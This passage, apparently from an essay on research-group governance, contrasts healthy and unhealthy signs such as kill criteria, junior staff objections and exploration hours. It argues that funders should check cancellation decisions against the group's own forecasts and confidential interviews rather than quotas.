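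| Kill criteria and their results | Some projects stop, and exceptions are rare and have written reasons | Every miss earns an extension |
| Objections from junior staff | The director answered them, and sometimes changed course | Nobody has objected for six months |
| Changes agreed at the last review | The group made most of them | The same lesson appears again |
| Exploration hours | People took most of the hours on the schedule | Urgent work cancelled every block |

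Cancelled projects are the most persuasive item, but a funder shouldn't set a quota for them. *Reconsidering the Celebration of Project Cancellations* argues that a project with a 20% chance of success can be well worth pursuing and still look like a failure early on, so people who celebrate quitting too quickly may lose rare but important successes.

The group's forecasts give a fairer test than a quota. Before the project started, the group estimated a 58.5% chance that the suite would miss its kill criterion. If it set equally demanding criteria for four unrelated projects, all four would pass only about 3% of the time. A board that saw four passes in a row should ask whether the criteria were easier than they looked or whether someone had judged the results too generously.

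Google DeepMind's warning about optimizing too hard for a milestone also applies to a board's inspections. If staff know that a funder will read the journal, they'll start writing it for the funder. Instead, the board member who hears unresolved objections could spend an afternoon a year with the original records. She could pick three objections and privately ask the people who raised them whether the replies dealt with their point. The funder would get her conclusions, and the records would stay with the group.
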